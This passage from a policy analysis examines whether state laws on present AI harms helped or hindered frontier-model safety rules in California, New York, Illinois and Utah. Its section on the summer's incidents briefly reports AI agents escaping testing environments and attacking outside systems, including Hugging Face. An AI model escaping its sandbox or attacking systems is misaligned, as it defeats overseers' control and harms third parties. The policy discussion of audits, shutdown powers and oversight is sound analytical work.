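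SB 813 adds a voluntary upper tier, in which an auditor can apply to become an independent verification organization. This status recognizes the auditor's expertise in assessing AI systems' risks and choosing ways to measure them. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending the status, for example after cybersecurity lapses or misleading statements in an audit report.

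A verification organization may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Assessors still have a commercial incentive to be lenient, since a harsh one may not get hired again. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

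Neither law requires developers to be audited, and SB 813 states this explicitly. A frontier developer can refuse every outside auditor and comply with both laws, although SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to using outside assessors. The registration rule may also miss some of the most important work on frontier models. Outsiders invited by a company to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon might not need to register, because they are examining the model's abilities and not necessarily the company's compliance with state law.

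An audited company gets a modest benefit in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The guide on Mondaq calls the phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. But the text doesn't specify which side an audit helps, and if the company had ignored an auditor's warning about a defect, the victim's lawyers would presumably want to use the audit too. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an early version of the bill that offered companies more. Outside bodies could certify AI systems, and a legal presumption might have protected the developers of certified models from liability.

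### Did the children's bills get in the way?

The children's package did not delay the auditor laws. Both houses approved the final version of SB 813 on 30 August, and Newsom signed the two auditor laws a day before he signed the children's bills.

AB 1405 had already been delayed a year, probably for reasons unrelated to child safety. Bauer-Kahan introduced it in February 2025 as a voluntary enrollment program for auditors. According to FastDemocracy, a Senate committee held the bill on 29 August 2025. The legislature was still working on that year's two chatbot bills at the time. The Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis that month had estimated that the program would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That is a more obvious reason to hold the bill than limited legislative time, though limited time could in principle explain it too.

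SB 813 became weaker in the summer of 2026. The version described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) would have created a seven-member AI Standards and Safety Commission to write minimum standards for complying with state law and "advanced safety standards" for systems that went well beyond the minimum. The final law gives California a way to vet auditors but omits the commission, which would have decided what a safe model looks like. Instead, the Government Operations Agency considers existing standards and convenes working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

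AB 1709, the children's bill on addictive features, was connected to the commission in a way that would have helped SB 813. It proposed an e-Safety Advisory Commission, and to avoid duplication, the July version of SB 813 would have given its own commission's work to that body if AB 1709 became law. AB 1709 became law with its commission intact, so without the later cuts to SB 813, a body created to protect children online would have set safety standards for AI models. The momentum hypothesis predicts this kind of shared institution.

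Business opposition is a more likely reason the commission was dropped. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people could not have the expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also complained that the bill did not specify whether the commission had to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedures. By 25 August, the bill gave the work to the Government Operations Agency instead, but the software association BSA still objected. It wanted legislators to establish where independent verification was necessary before regulating the organizations that might carry it out.

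TechNet came closest to using a children's bill as a substitute. It opposed SB 813 partly because the state was already negotiating audits for "frontier AI models" through SB 1119 and its companion bill, AB 2023, and warned that California would end up with two inconsistent systems. TechNet overstated the overlap, since those bills covered companion chatbots and not frontier models in general. Its argument also failed to stop SB 813. The Senate had passed an earlier version 31 to 7 in January, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813*, and approved the weaker final version 37 to 0. The Assembly vote was 67 to 6.

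The children's package attracted more attention than the auditor laws. Newsom signed it at a children's museum near San Francisco, accompanied by his wife and legislators, and Maria Raine, Adam's mother, spoke at the event. The Associated Press covered the auditor laws in the last paragraph of its article that day. Newsom had signed those laws the day before, so the lost publicity could not weaken them. It could have mattered later if the public had concluded that California had dealt with AI, but Newsom's executive order put the auditor laws back in the news the following week.

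### What the order commands

The order directs the Government Operations Agency to carry out the auditor laws faster and to convene experts to recommend changes to state law.

SB 813 gave the agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors could qualify as verification organizations. The order moves this deadline to 1 May 2027 and requires the agency to have the auditor registry working by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The guide on Mondaq gives the December date for the registry in one place and 1 May in another, but the May date seems to be the deadline for verification organizations, given by mistake.

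The order does not require the widely reported "kill switch", a means of shutting down a dangerous model. According to the governor's press release, reprinted by Random Lengths News as *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the experts were to consider whether the law should require frontier developers to have a switch that outsiders regularly test. They were also to consider placing verification organizations inside developers' labs, having those organizations verify the documents that SB 53 requires, and widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control.

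SB 1047 included a similar shutdown duty. Senator Wiener commended the order in CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) and said he was glad to see his 2024 framework "still being used to guide policy in 2026".

Newsom's press release also lists California's existing laws on children and chatbots, deepfakes, privacy, fraud and other subjects, and claims that they address "nearly every major area of AI policy". He had used a similar list when he vetoed SB 1047, to show that he was not neglecting AI. Two years later the list was longer, and it appeared in an announcement that the state needed stricter frontier rules. A governor can evidently cite a record of harm laws either to show that he has done enough or to present himself as the right person to do more.

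### The November recommendations

The agency's document, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, the order's deadline, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom presented it two days later. The outside experts were Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; Rob Reich of Stanford; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins; and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer.

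The recommendations went well beyond the order's questions. The governor's announcement, reprinted in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), calls for the state to set baseline standards and for companies to undergo independent testing while they train, develop and deploy their models. It also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The table compares the main recommendations with the law as it stood.

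| Subject | Law in autumn 2026 | What the order asked about | What the experts recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Voluntary | Verification organizations inside labs, and verification of SB 53 documents | Mandatory testing by licensed organizations at every stage |
| Shutdown | No duty | A kill switch that outsiders test | Developers show that they can shut models down, and the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
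| Incident reports | Usually within 15 days, with a narrow definition of loss of control | A wider definition | A wider definition and a 48-hour deadline |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Not listed | Contractors and former employees too |
| AI that develops AI | No limit | Not listed | State limits, and disclosure of the computing power used |

Under the proposal, officials could order a shutdown only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed.

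The experts also suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies would no longer choose who examined them, the weakness Saurous had described. They also called for state standards, which would restore much of what SB 813 had lost along with its commission.

Parts of this program are stricter than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, which gave officials no comparable emergency power and allowed 72 hours for incident reports. But making recommendations carries much less political risk for a departing governor than signing that bill would have. They bind nobody unless the legislature acts, and Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, could take credit for proposals that his successor would have to defend against the industry.

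Newsom had floated a special legislative session in September. In November, CalMatters reported that legislators could introduce new bills when they returned on 7 December, so the state entered December with proposals but no new frontier-model rule. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to move quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Wiener will not carry the bill in Sacramento, because voters elected him to Congress, where he has promised to introduce AI safety legislation. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the week of the recommendations, without waiting for a new law, over cyberattacks by its agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps.

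### Shared authors and shared audits

The evidence on people and methods fits the momentum hypothesis better, mainly because of Bauer-Kahan. She wrote AB 1405 and the vetoed chatbot bill AB 1064, and she co-wrote SB 1119. She also chaired the committee that reviewed SB 813 and presented the bill on the Assembly floor, according to the roll call in LegiScan's *CA SB813*.

She made a similar case for both causes. After Newsom signed the auditor laws, she said the industry could not "simply grade its own homework", CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. A day later, at the children's museum, she compared technology to cribs and car seats, which companies must design to be safe.

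But AB 1405 cannot have grown out of her work on chatbots in the way the momentum hypothesis requires, because she introduced the bill in February 2025, eight months before Newsom signed California's first companion-chatbot law. LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB1405 Compare Versions* lists Wiener, the legislature's leading advocate of frontier-model rules, as her coauthor.

SB 813 is also linked to frontier-model policy. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, said it put into law one of the main recommendations of the governor's AI panel, whose report had shaped SB 53. But McNerney had introduced the bill before the panel published its final report, so the panel may have strengthened his case more than it gave him the idea.

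Independent audits are a more substantial link between the two kinds of law. In its July analysis, the Assembly committee listed earlier versions of SB 53, SB 243 and AB 1064 that had contained audit requirements, along with bills on automated decisions and health care. No such requirement had yet become law. The committee suggested a reason by quoting business groups' objection that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and had no common standards or professional oversight. Registering and credentialing auditors partly addresses that objection for audits on every subject. The removal of audit requirements from chatbot bills therefore helped make the case for SB 813 and AB 1405. This differs from the momentum hypothesis, which is about harm laws that pass.

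SB 1119 differs in that it kept its audit requirement and became law. It was probably the first California law to require independent audits of AI systems, since the committee had found none two months earlier. Its audits also seem to fit AB 1405's definition, because they check whether an operator complies with state law. The first audits are due by January 2029, when registration becomes compulsory. Chatbot companies could therefore give the new profession its first steady work, and experienced auditors would then be available if a later law required audits of frontier models.

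This is the most plausible way a Californian harm law could help a frontier-model rule, but in 2026 it was still a forecast. Auditing a chatbot's parental controls may teach little about testing a model for biological weapons risk. Legislators also made audits compulsory for children's chatbots but left them voluntary for the most powerful models. The popularity of child-safety rules may explain that difference. The idea that the children's law relieved pressure for frontier rules does not explain it well, because SB 813 already described a voluntary scheme before Newsom signed SB 1119.

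The November experts expected auditing for catastrophic risk to help with other harms, rather than the reverse. Their recommendations deal only with catastrophic risk and leave out discrimination, job loss and harm to children. But they argued that once the state has credentialed auditors to test models for catastrophic risk, evaluating models for other harms will become easier.

Child-safety groups also remained interested in wider AI rules. Children Now and Mothers Against Media Addiction both supported SB 813 in July 2026, after the legislature had passed several children's online-safety laws in 2025. Mothers Against Media Addiction had already backed SB 53, so its interest in frontier AI predated those victories and continued after them, contrary to the idea that supporters stop campaigning once they win a harm law. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organization, supported SB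 813 and AB 1405 as companion bills.

### The summer's incidents

The executive order has an obvious cause other than harm laws. In July, agents built on OpenAI models escaped a testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents from Anthropic also escaped tests and attacked outside systems. In early September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that the people developing AI sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026).

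Newsom cites the Hugging Face attack in his press release, and in the order he asks the experts to bring such incidents within California's reporting rules. The attack had shown how narrowly SB 53 defines an incident, less than a year after Newsom signed the law. President Trump had dismissed the fears about AI as a hoax that week, which also gave Newsom a political reason to act. These events explain nearly everything about the order, including its date, and it is hard to find anything in it that depended on a children's law.

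They explain much less about the auditor laws. McNerney and Bauer-Kahan introduced their bills in February 2025, and the Senate first passed SB 813 six months before the Hugging Face attack. Coxon resigned after the legislature had finished its work. The July attack may have won votes for the final version of SB 813, but removing the commission may have done so too. Senator Chris Cabaldon, who chaired the committee on technology, told the Los Angeles Times that he had planned even the state Senate's AI hearings that autumn before the alarm.

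At the signing, McNerney used the latest warnings to justify his bill, saying that "just this week we learned" that powerful AI systems posed real threats to humanity. The warnings may have made a veto more embarrassing, but there is little sign that Newsom was inclined to veto a voluntary scheme that followed his own panel's advice.

The incidents also limit what September can show about substitution. If the children's package slightly reduced demand for frontier rules, alarm over the summer's AI cyberattacks would have hidden the effect. September's events show little more than that the package did not fully offset that alarm.

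### Support from the companies

Company support better explains the auditor laws' easy passage. Anthropic supported both, according to the Associated Press, and had been moving towards compulsory audits since before the Hugging Face attack. In 2024 the company favored outside testing but wanted to develop it gradually. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency", which was SB 53's approach. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models, and regulators to block or reverse the release of any that did not meet high safety standards.

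OpenAI and Anthropic both backed an Illinois bill requiring annual audits, and by mid-September both had committed to third-party monitoring of their own work. By then, the leading developers had accepted more outside scrutiny than SB 813 and AB 1405 required.

TechNet, BSA and the Chamber of Commerce objected, so the industry was not united. But Newsom no longer faced opposition from all three of OpenAI, Google and Meta, as he had over SB 1047 in 2024. The auditor laws also posed little threat to the companies. A developer that already hires outside evaluators loses almost nothing if the state checks those evaluators' credentials, and it stands to gain if a later law makes its competitors hire evaluators too.

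## New York, Illinois and the states that passed only harm laws

New York and Illinois have followed California in adopting frontier-model rules, under Governors Kathy Hochul and JB Pritzker, and both states also have laws against harms that AI already causes. California's record is therefore less likely to reflect only the habits of one governor. In Utah, a bill that combined child-safety and frontier-model duties died in March 2026.

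### New York's chatbot law

In May 2025, Hochul signed the first state law on companion chatbots as part of the state budget, according to Pluribus News. Operators must regularly remind users that they are not communicating with a human, and must detect when users express thoughts of suicide or self-harm and refer them to a crisis service. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the law as "slipped into a budget bill", so its passage is weak evidence of how much legislators cared about chatbots. Another budget bill that year banned deepfakes depicting child sexual abuse.

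The chatbot law did not end the legislature's interest in regulating AI. In June, a month after Hochul signed it, the legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish a safety protocol, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and withhold any model they found to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

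Legislators had cut third-party audits and whistleblower protections from Bores's original bill. His office said New York's labor law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the bill. The chatbot law took effect on 5 November, and she marked the occasion with an open letter calling on AI companies to put its safety features in place, as WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) reported. She used the threat of a veto to rewrite the bill rather than vetoing it, although the chatbot law would have given her strong political cover for a veto, since it was the first of its kind in the country and dealt with a subject that worried parents.

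### How Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then pass a second bill changing it. These changes, called chapter amendments, let a governor get a bill revised in a few weeks, whereas Newsom needed a veto and another legislative session.

Hochul first proposed rewriting the entire bill to copy California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She treated this as her best offer, and legislators at first refused to weaken the bill that much. They won back several provisions, and she signed the original bill on 19 December 2025. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

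The table compares the bill that the legislature passed with the final law.

| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | Final law | Where the final version came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus smaller models trained to mimic larger ones | More than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | California |
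| Dangerous models | No release if the developer finds an unreasonable risk | Developers assess the risk and publish a summary | California |
| Size of harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | California |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | The RAISE Act, with California's 24-hour rule |
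| Oversight | Attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, while the attorney general sues for penalties | New |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | California's maximum, tripled for repeat violations |

The sponsors' largest loss was the ban on releasing dangerous models. Newsom had vetoed a similar ban in SB 1047, and Wiener left it out of SB 53. Two governors have therefore accepted disclosure requirements but rejected a rule that could block the release of a frontier model.

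The change to a revenue threshold also exempts from the heaviest duties some AI developers that raise enormous sums from investors but earn little or nothing. City & State New York says that the original test would have covered more companies in countries such as China, where companies generally have lower revenues.

In other respects, the New York law is stricter than California's. A developer must report an incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred. Its safety framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk. Large developers must also register with the new office and pay for its work. The office can write regulations, including additional reporting requirements, so New York can tighten parts of its law without passing another bill. California's emergency office has no such broad power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance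 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### What weakened the RAISE Act

The chatbot law probably did not cause these cuts. In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", which is a complaint about the drafting. The text she proposed to fix this came from another frontier-model rule.

SB 53 therefore did far more to weaken the RAISE Act than any harm law did. It gave Hochul a milder alternative on the same subject, which California had already adopted and the leading developers were preparing to follow. Similarly, SB 243 gave Newsom a milder alternative when he rejected AB 1064, the stricter chatbot bill. In both cases the milder bill covered the same products and dangers as the stricter one. No deepfake or election law could substitute for a frontier-model rule in this way.

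SB 53 may also have saved the RAISE Act from a veto by giving Hochul a version she could sign. After the deal, Bores said New York had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", as some in the industry had claimed, but "merely a first step". New York's experience doesn't settle the earlier dispute over whether a weak frontier-model law helps or hinders a stricter one, because SB 53 pulled the state's bill down towards California's standard, but the sponsors then used that standard as the floor for their negotiations.

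There is little sign that the chatbot law built momentum for the RAISE Act either. The RAISE Act's final text, published by the New York State Senate, defines an AI model the same way SB 53 does. The Department of Financial Services was a natural place for the new office because it had regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the Internet and Technology Committee, spoke for the chatbot law, while Gounardes and Bores sponsored the RAISE Act.

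In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes and Bores cite expert warnings about biological attacks and loss of control, and complain that technology lobbyists and investors spent millions against the RAISE Act. They do not mention the chatbot law. If they had seen the RAISE Act as the next step after that law, the press release would have been an obvious place to say so, but the omission is only weak evidence because sponsors use press releases to praise their own bill.

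Federal politics gave Hochul another reason to sign. President Trump had issued an order against state AI laws a week earlier (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). In a post on X quoted by City & State New York, Hochul claimed that she wanted to protect people from AI and that Washington did not. She would have found that claim much harder to make if she had vetoed the bill.

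### Illinois and the return of audits

Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to impose safety duties on large AI developers, after California and New York. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

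Illinois's law follows the other two laws in most respects but adds an annual independent audit. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law sets requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, update them every month, and send a summary to directors and officers every quarter.

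SB 53 and the RAISE Act both lost their audit requirements before becoming law. Audits survived in Illinois, which is the clearest case so far of a frontier-model rule growing stronger as it moved from state to state.

The positions of the leading companies probably explain much of this. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). At a hearing in April 2026, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI said the federal government was still best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction by adopting "aligned frameworks". TechNet objected at a committee hearing in May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against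 it.

Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocate who helped shape the bill, pointed out that the auditor only checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. A developer with an inadequate framework can pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. Wisor wanted the next law to have outsiders judge a model's risks and whether it is ready for release.

### Present harms in the Illinois debate

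Illinois had already acted on at least one present harm when Pritzker signed SB 315. Three days before the signing, Capitol News Illinois reported that a new law was taking effect as schools struggled with AI cyberbullying and deepfakes. That law evidently did not stop legislators from passing a frontier-model rule almost without opposition.

No one Dougherty quotes from the signing or the hearings said that a deepfake, election or child-safety law had helped SB 315 or was a reason to do less. Pritzker and the Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, justified the bill by saying that Congress had failed to act. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, argued that the dangers were no longer theoretical. He cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility, and he alluded to Anthropic's Mythos model.

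Didech used recent harms to argue for a frontier-model rule, as the California Assembly's privacy committee had done when it cited deepfakes in its analysis of SB 53. Both arguments drew on the harms and did not mention the laws against them. This momentum comes from news of the harms, so a state that had never passed a harm law would have it too. It could even be stronger there, because no one could reply that the legislature had already dealt with the problem.

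The sponsors also saw more work to do on AI after the frontier-model rule. Didech said legislators still needed to examine AI's risks to public safety in medical care and education. In New York, Hochul has also proposed a ban on sharing false election information, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

### Counting the states

Almost every state now has a harm law, but only three have a frontier-model rule. In January, Ballotpedia counted 46 states with laws on sexual deepfakes and 28 with laws on election deepfakes. Chatbot laws are newer. New York and California passed theirs in 2025, and Brennen's mid-2026 count adds 14 more. If each of those came from a different state, about 16 states had a chatbot law by July. Some of these laws, including New York's, protect users of all ages, not only children.

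The table sorts the fifty states by whether they have either kind of law. It combines the January count of sexual-deepfake laws with the July count of frontier-model rules, so two of the figures are limits rather than exact numbers.

| | Frontier-model rule | No frontier-model rule |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one harm law** | 3 (California, Illinois and New York) | At least 43 |
| **No harm law** | 0 | At most 4 |

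The 43 states in the top right have passed harm laws but no frontier-model rule, so harm laws are not enough to produce one. Some of these states may adopt one later, but a legislature can ban sexual deepfakes without regulating frontier models.

The left-hand column is weak evidence for momentum, because every state with a frontier-model rule also has a harm law, but so does nearly every other state. If three of the fifty states had adopted frontier-model rules at random, all three would have come from the 46 with sexual-deepfake laws about 77% of the time.

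The absence of frontier-model rules in the four states without harm laws is no more informative. The 46 states with harm laws have produced three such rules, a rate of about 6.5%. At that rate, the other four would be expected to produce about a quarter of one rule between them, so finding none is likely even if harm laws make no difference. To measure the effect of harm laws, researchers need a fair number of states without them, and few are left.

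Election-deepfake laws offer a better comparison, because 22 states did not have one in January. But only three states have frontier-model rules, which is too few for any test. Even if all three were among the 28 states with election-deepfake laws, that would happen by chance about one time in six.

Researchers could instead compare how many AI laws each state has passed. MultiState counted ten in New York in 2025 alone and 24 in California between 2018 and the autumn of 2024. But states that pass many AI laws probably also have more legislative staff, more technology companies and more public interest in AI, any of which could lead to a frontier-model rule even without deepfake laws.

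### Why so few states have frontier-model rules

The gap between 46 and three exaggerates the difference in demand for the two kinds of law. A state that wants to punish people who distribute sexual deepfakes generally needs its own law, because California cannot prosecute an offence committed entirely in Ohio. A frontier-model rule covers a handful of companies that sell the same models everywhere, so once California makes them publish their safety frameworks, people in Ohio can read the frameworks too.

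A fourth or fifth state therefore gains little by copying SB 53 unless it adds something, as Illinois did with audits. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market, enough in their view to create a national standard in practice. A legislator elsewhere could care strongly about catastrophic risk and still reasonably decide that the existing laws are enough for now. This would also be a kind of substitution, but other states' frontier-model laws, rather than harm laws, would be taking the place of a new frontier-model law.

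The timing of the laws supports the same conclusion. Salib (2025), defending the RAISE Act in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, observed that no state had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk in June 2025. California had passed its first deepfake laws in 2019, and in 2024 it became the 19th state to extend its law on child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images, according to MultiState. Legislatures thus spent years passing harm laws without adopting any frontier-model rules. After Newsom signed SB 53, two more states adopted such rules in just over nine months.

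Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, had predicted something like this. He argued that a single well-drafted state law would not create a confusing patchwork, because other states could copy it far more easily than write their own. He had the RAISE Act in mind as the model, but states copied SB 53 instead. If one AI law builds momentum for another, the effect seems much stronger between laws of the same kind.

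### Utah's combined bill

Utah's HB 286, by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, is the most useful failed bill to examine because it combined frontier-model and child-safety duties. The bill's text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have required a frontier developer with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a "public safety plan" for catastrophic risks. Such a developer would also have had to publish and follow a "child protection plan" if it ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use.

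Both plans required the developer to explain how it assessed and reduced the risks, used outside assessors and responded to incidents. Before releasing a model, it had to publish a summary of its assessments. It had 15 days to report a serious incident of either kind to the state's AI office, and faced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A child-safety incident was one in which a chatbot treated a minor in a way that, if a human had done the same, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress.

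HB 286 borrowed heavily from SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk, but its reporting rule was stricter in two ways. Developers would have had to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, and any loss of control that materially increased catastrophic risk. Californian experts recommended a wider definition of loss of control only later that year, after the summer's incidents.

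Tokson and colleagues argued that rules for present harms and catastrophic risks could use the same methods, and HB 286 is close to what they had in mind. The same assessor could have checked both plans. The bill also gave parents' groups a reason to campaign for a frontier-model rule, which a separate child-safety bill would not have done.

A Utah House committee recommended H.B. 286 on 27 January 2026 by 8 votes to 0, with two members absent or not voting, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026). On 5 February the House "circled" the bill, or put it on hold, as PRIA's *Utah H.B. 286* (2026) shows. The bill never came back for a vote and died when the session ended on 6 March.

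### Who stopped HB 286

Most accounts blame the White House, which sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo on 12 February. In the memo, reproduced in the White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), officials said they were "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable".

The House put the bill on hold a week before that memo, so the memo cannot have caused the hold. But White House officials had also been privately urging Fiefia not to move the bill, in several conversations over about two weeks, according to a source quoted on 15 February in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Those conversations probably began around the start of the month, early enough to explain the hold. Stateside's *2026 Utah Legislative Session Wrap Up* (2026) also attributes the bill's failure to White House opposition.

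Satisfied legislators are a less likely explanation, though one remark by House Speaker Mike Schultz comes close to what the substitution hypothesis predicts. He said he understood the administration's concerns about HB 286 and that the House would keep studying the bill. He also promised that it would "for sure" move forward with HB 438, a companion-chatbot bill (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). Schultz could set the frontier bill aside while assuring parents that a child-safety bill was coming.

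But he did not argue that the chatbot bill made HB 286 unnecessary. He said he worried that the state would be telling the federal government what to do on national security. Republican leaders in Utah also opposed regulating how companies develop AI, because they feared that developers would leave the country. Fiefia replied that his bill would not regulate development and that he was only asking companies to explain how they would keep people safe. The leaders' objection would have applied even without a chatbot bill.

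The chatbot bill then failed too. It would have required hourly reminders to minors that they were not talking to a human, and banned chatbots from promoting suicide, self-harm or sexual behavior to them. The House passed it 68 to 1, but the Senate rejected it 15 to 12 on 5 March, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026). Because the bill never became law, it cannot have relieved pressure as an enacted law would, but the expectation that it would pass may have made it easier to leave HB 286 on hold. The vote also shows that child-safety bills can fail even when they contain no frontier-model duties for opponents to attack.

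Supporters of the combined bill, HB 286, kept pushing for it even while a narrower bill on children and chatbots was advancing and seemed likely to pass. Fiefia sponsored both bills. ParentsRISE!, a group of parents that campaigns for online safety, wrote to the governor and legislative leaders asking them to move HB 286 forward, and called it "the bare minimum" of accountability.

Of the three bills, only HB 276 on deepfakes became law. It covers fake intimate images and standards for tracing the origin of digital content, according to Legilist's *HB 276* (2026). Its sponsor, Ariel Defay, had developed it with the state's AI office and companies in the industry, and the House passed it unanimously. Utah therefore ended the session with another harm law and no frontier-model rule. Federal officials had objected to HB 286, and state leaders declined to fight them over it. That explains the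 outcome better than substitution does, even though a simple tally of laws would look like substitution.

### A bill with no route to revision

Leicht had expected opponents of a combined bill to negotiate the removal of its frontier provisions and let the popular child-safety part pass. In Utah, the White House instead rejected the whole bill and suggested no changes. The president had hinted in his executive order that states could still regulate AI to protect children, according to Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026), but HB 286 failed despite its child protection plan.

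This left Fiefia worse off than Wiener in 2024 or Bores in 2025. Newsom and Hochul both explained what they disliked, and Hochul supplied replacement text, so the sponsors could write something the governor would sign. Fiefia had a one-sentence memo, and according to Axios's source, nothing would satisfy the White House official. He said he would spend the months between sessions refining his approach with the industry and others. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* predicted a narrower bill the next year, but nobody has told him which provisions are the problem, so it is hard to see which ones he should narrow.

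An earlier bill in Connecticut failed for a different reason. Senator James Maroney's broad AI bill passed the state Senate in 2024 but stalled in the House because Governor Ned Lamont did not support it, MultiState reported. Lamont worried that Connecticut would be an outlier. The bill was not a frontier-model rule, but the same worry could stop such a rule in any small state that had to act first. SB 53 has largely removed that worry for states willing to copy it, which deepfake laws could not have done.

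## Federal law: child-safety exceptions in proposals to override state AI rules

Lawmakers in Congress can openly propose the trade that the substitution hypothesis describes. A federal law can override state AI laws (preemption) but spare those that protect children. States would then keep their most popular AI laws and lose rules such as SB 53. The White House and members of both parties have proposed several versions since 2025, but Congress had enacted none by December 2026.

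The child-safety exceptions may split the opposition to preemption. Parents' groups would have less reason to fight it once the laws they support are exempt, and frontier-model rules would lose their most popular supporters. Another reading is that concern about child safety kept preemption from passing, so the child-safety laws have protected less popular AI laws.

### From the TAKE IT DOWN Act to the moratorium

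The main federal law on near-term harms is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, real or AI-generated intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed the bill without a recorded vote, and the House passed it by 409 to 2. Like California's deepfake laws, it targets the people who publish the images and the platforms that host them, and does not require AI developers to assess their models.

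Three days after Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI models and systems for ten years. The bill contained no federal frontier-model rule to replace them. This move against state AI regulation right after a deepfake law fits substitution, but House Republicans had drafted the moratorium before the signing. The moratorium was also one provision in a huge tax and spending bill that passed by a single vote, so the result is a poor measure of members' views on AI.

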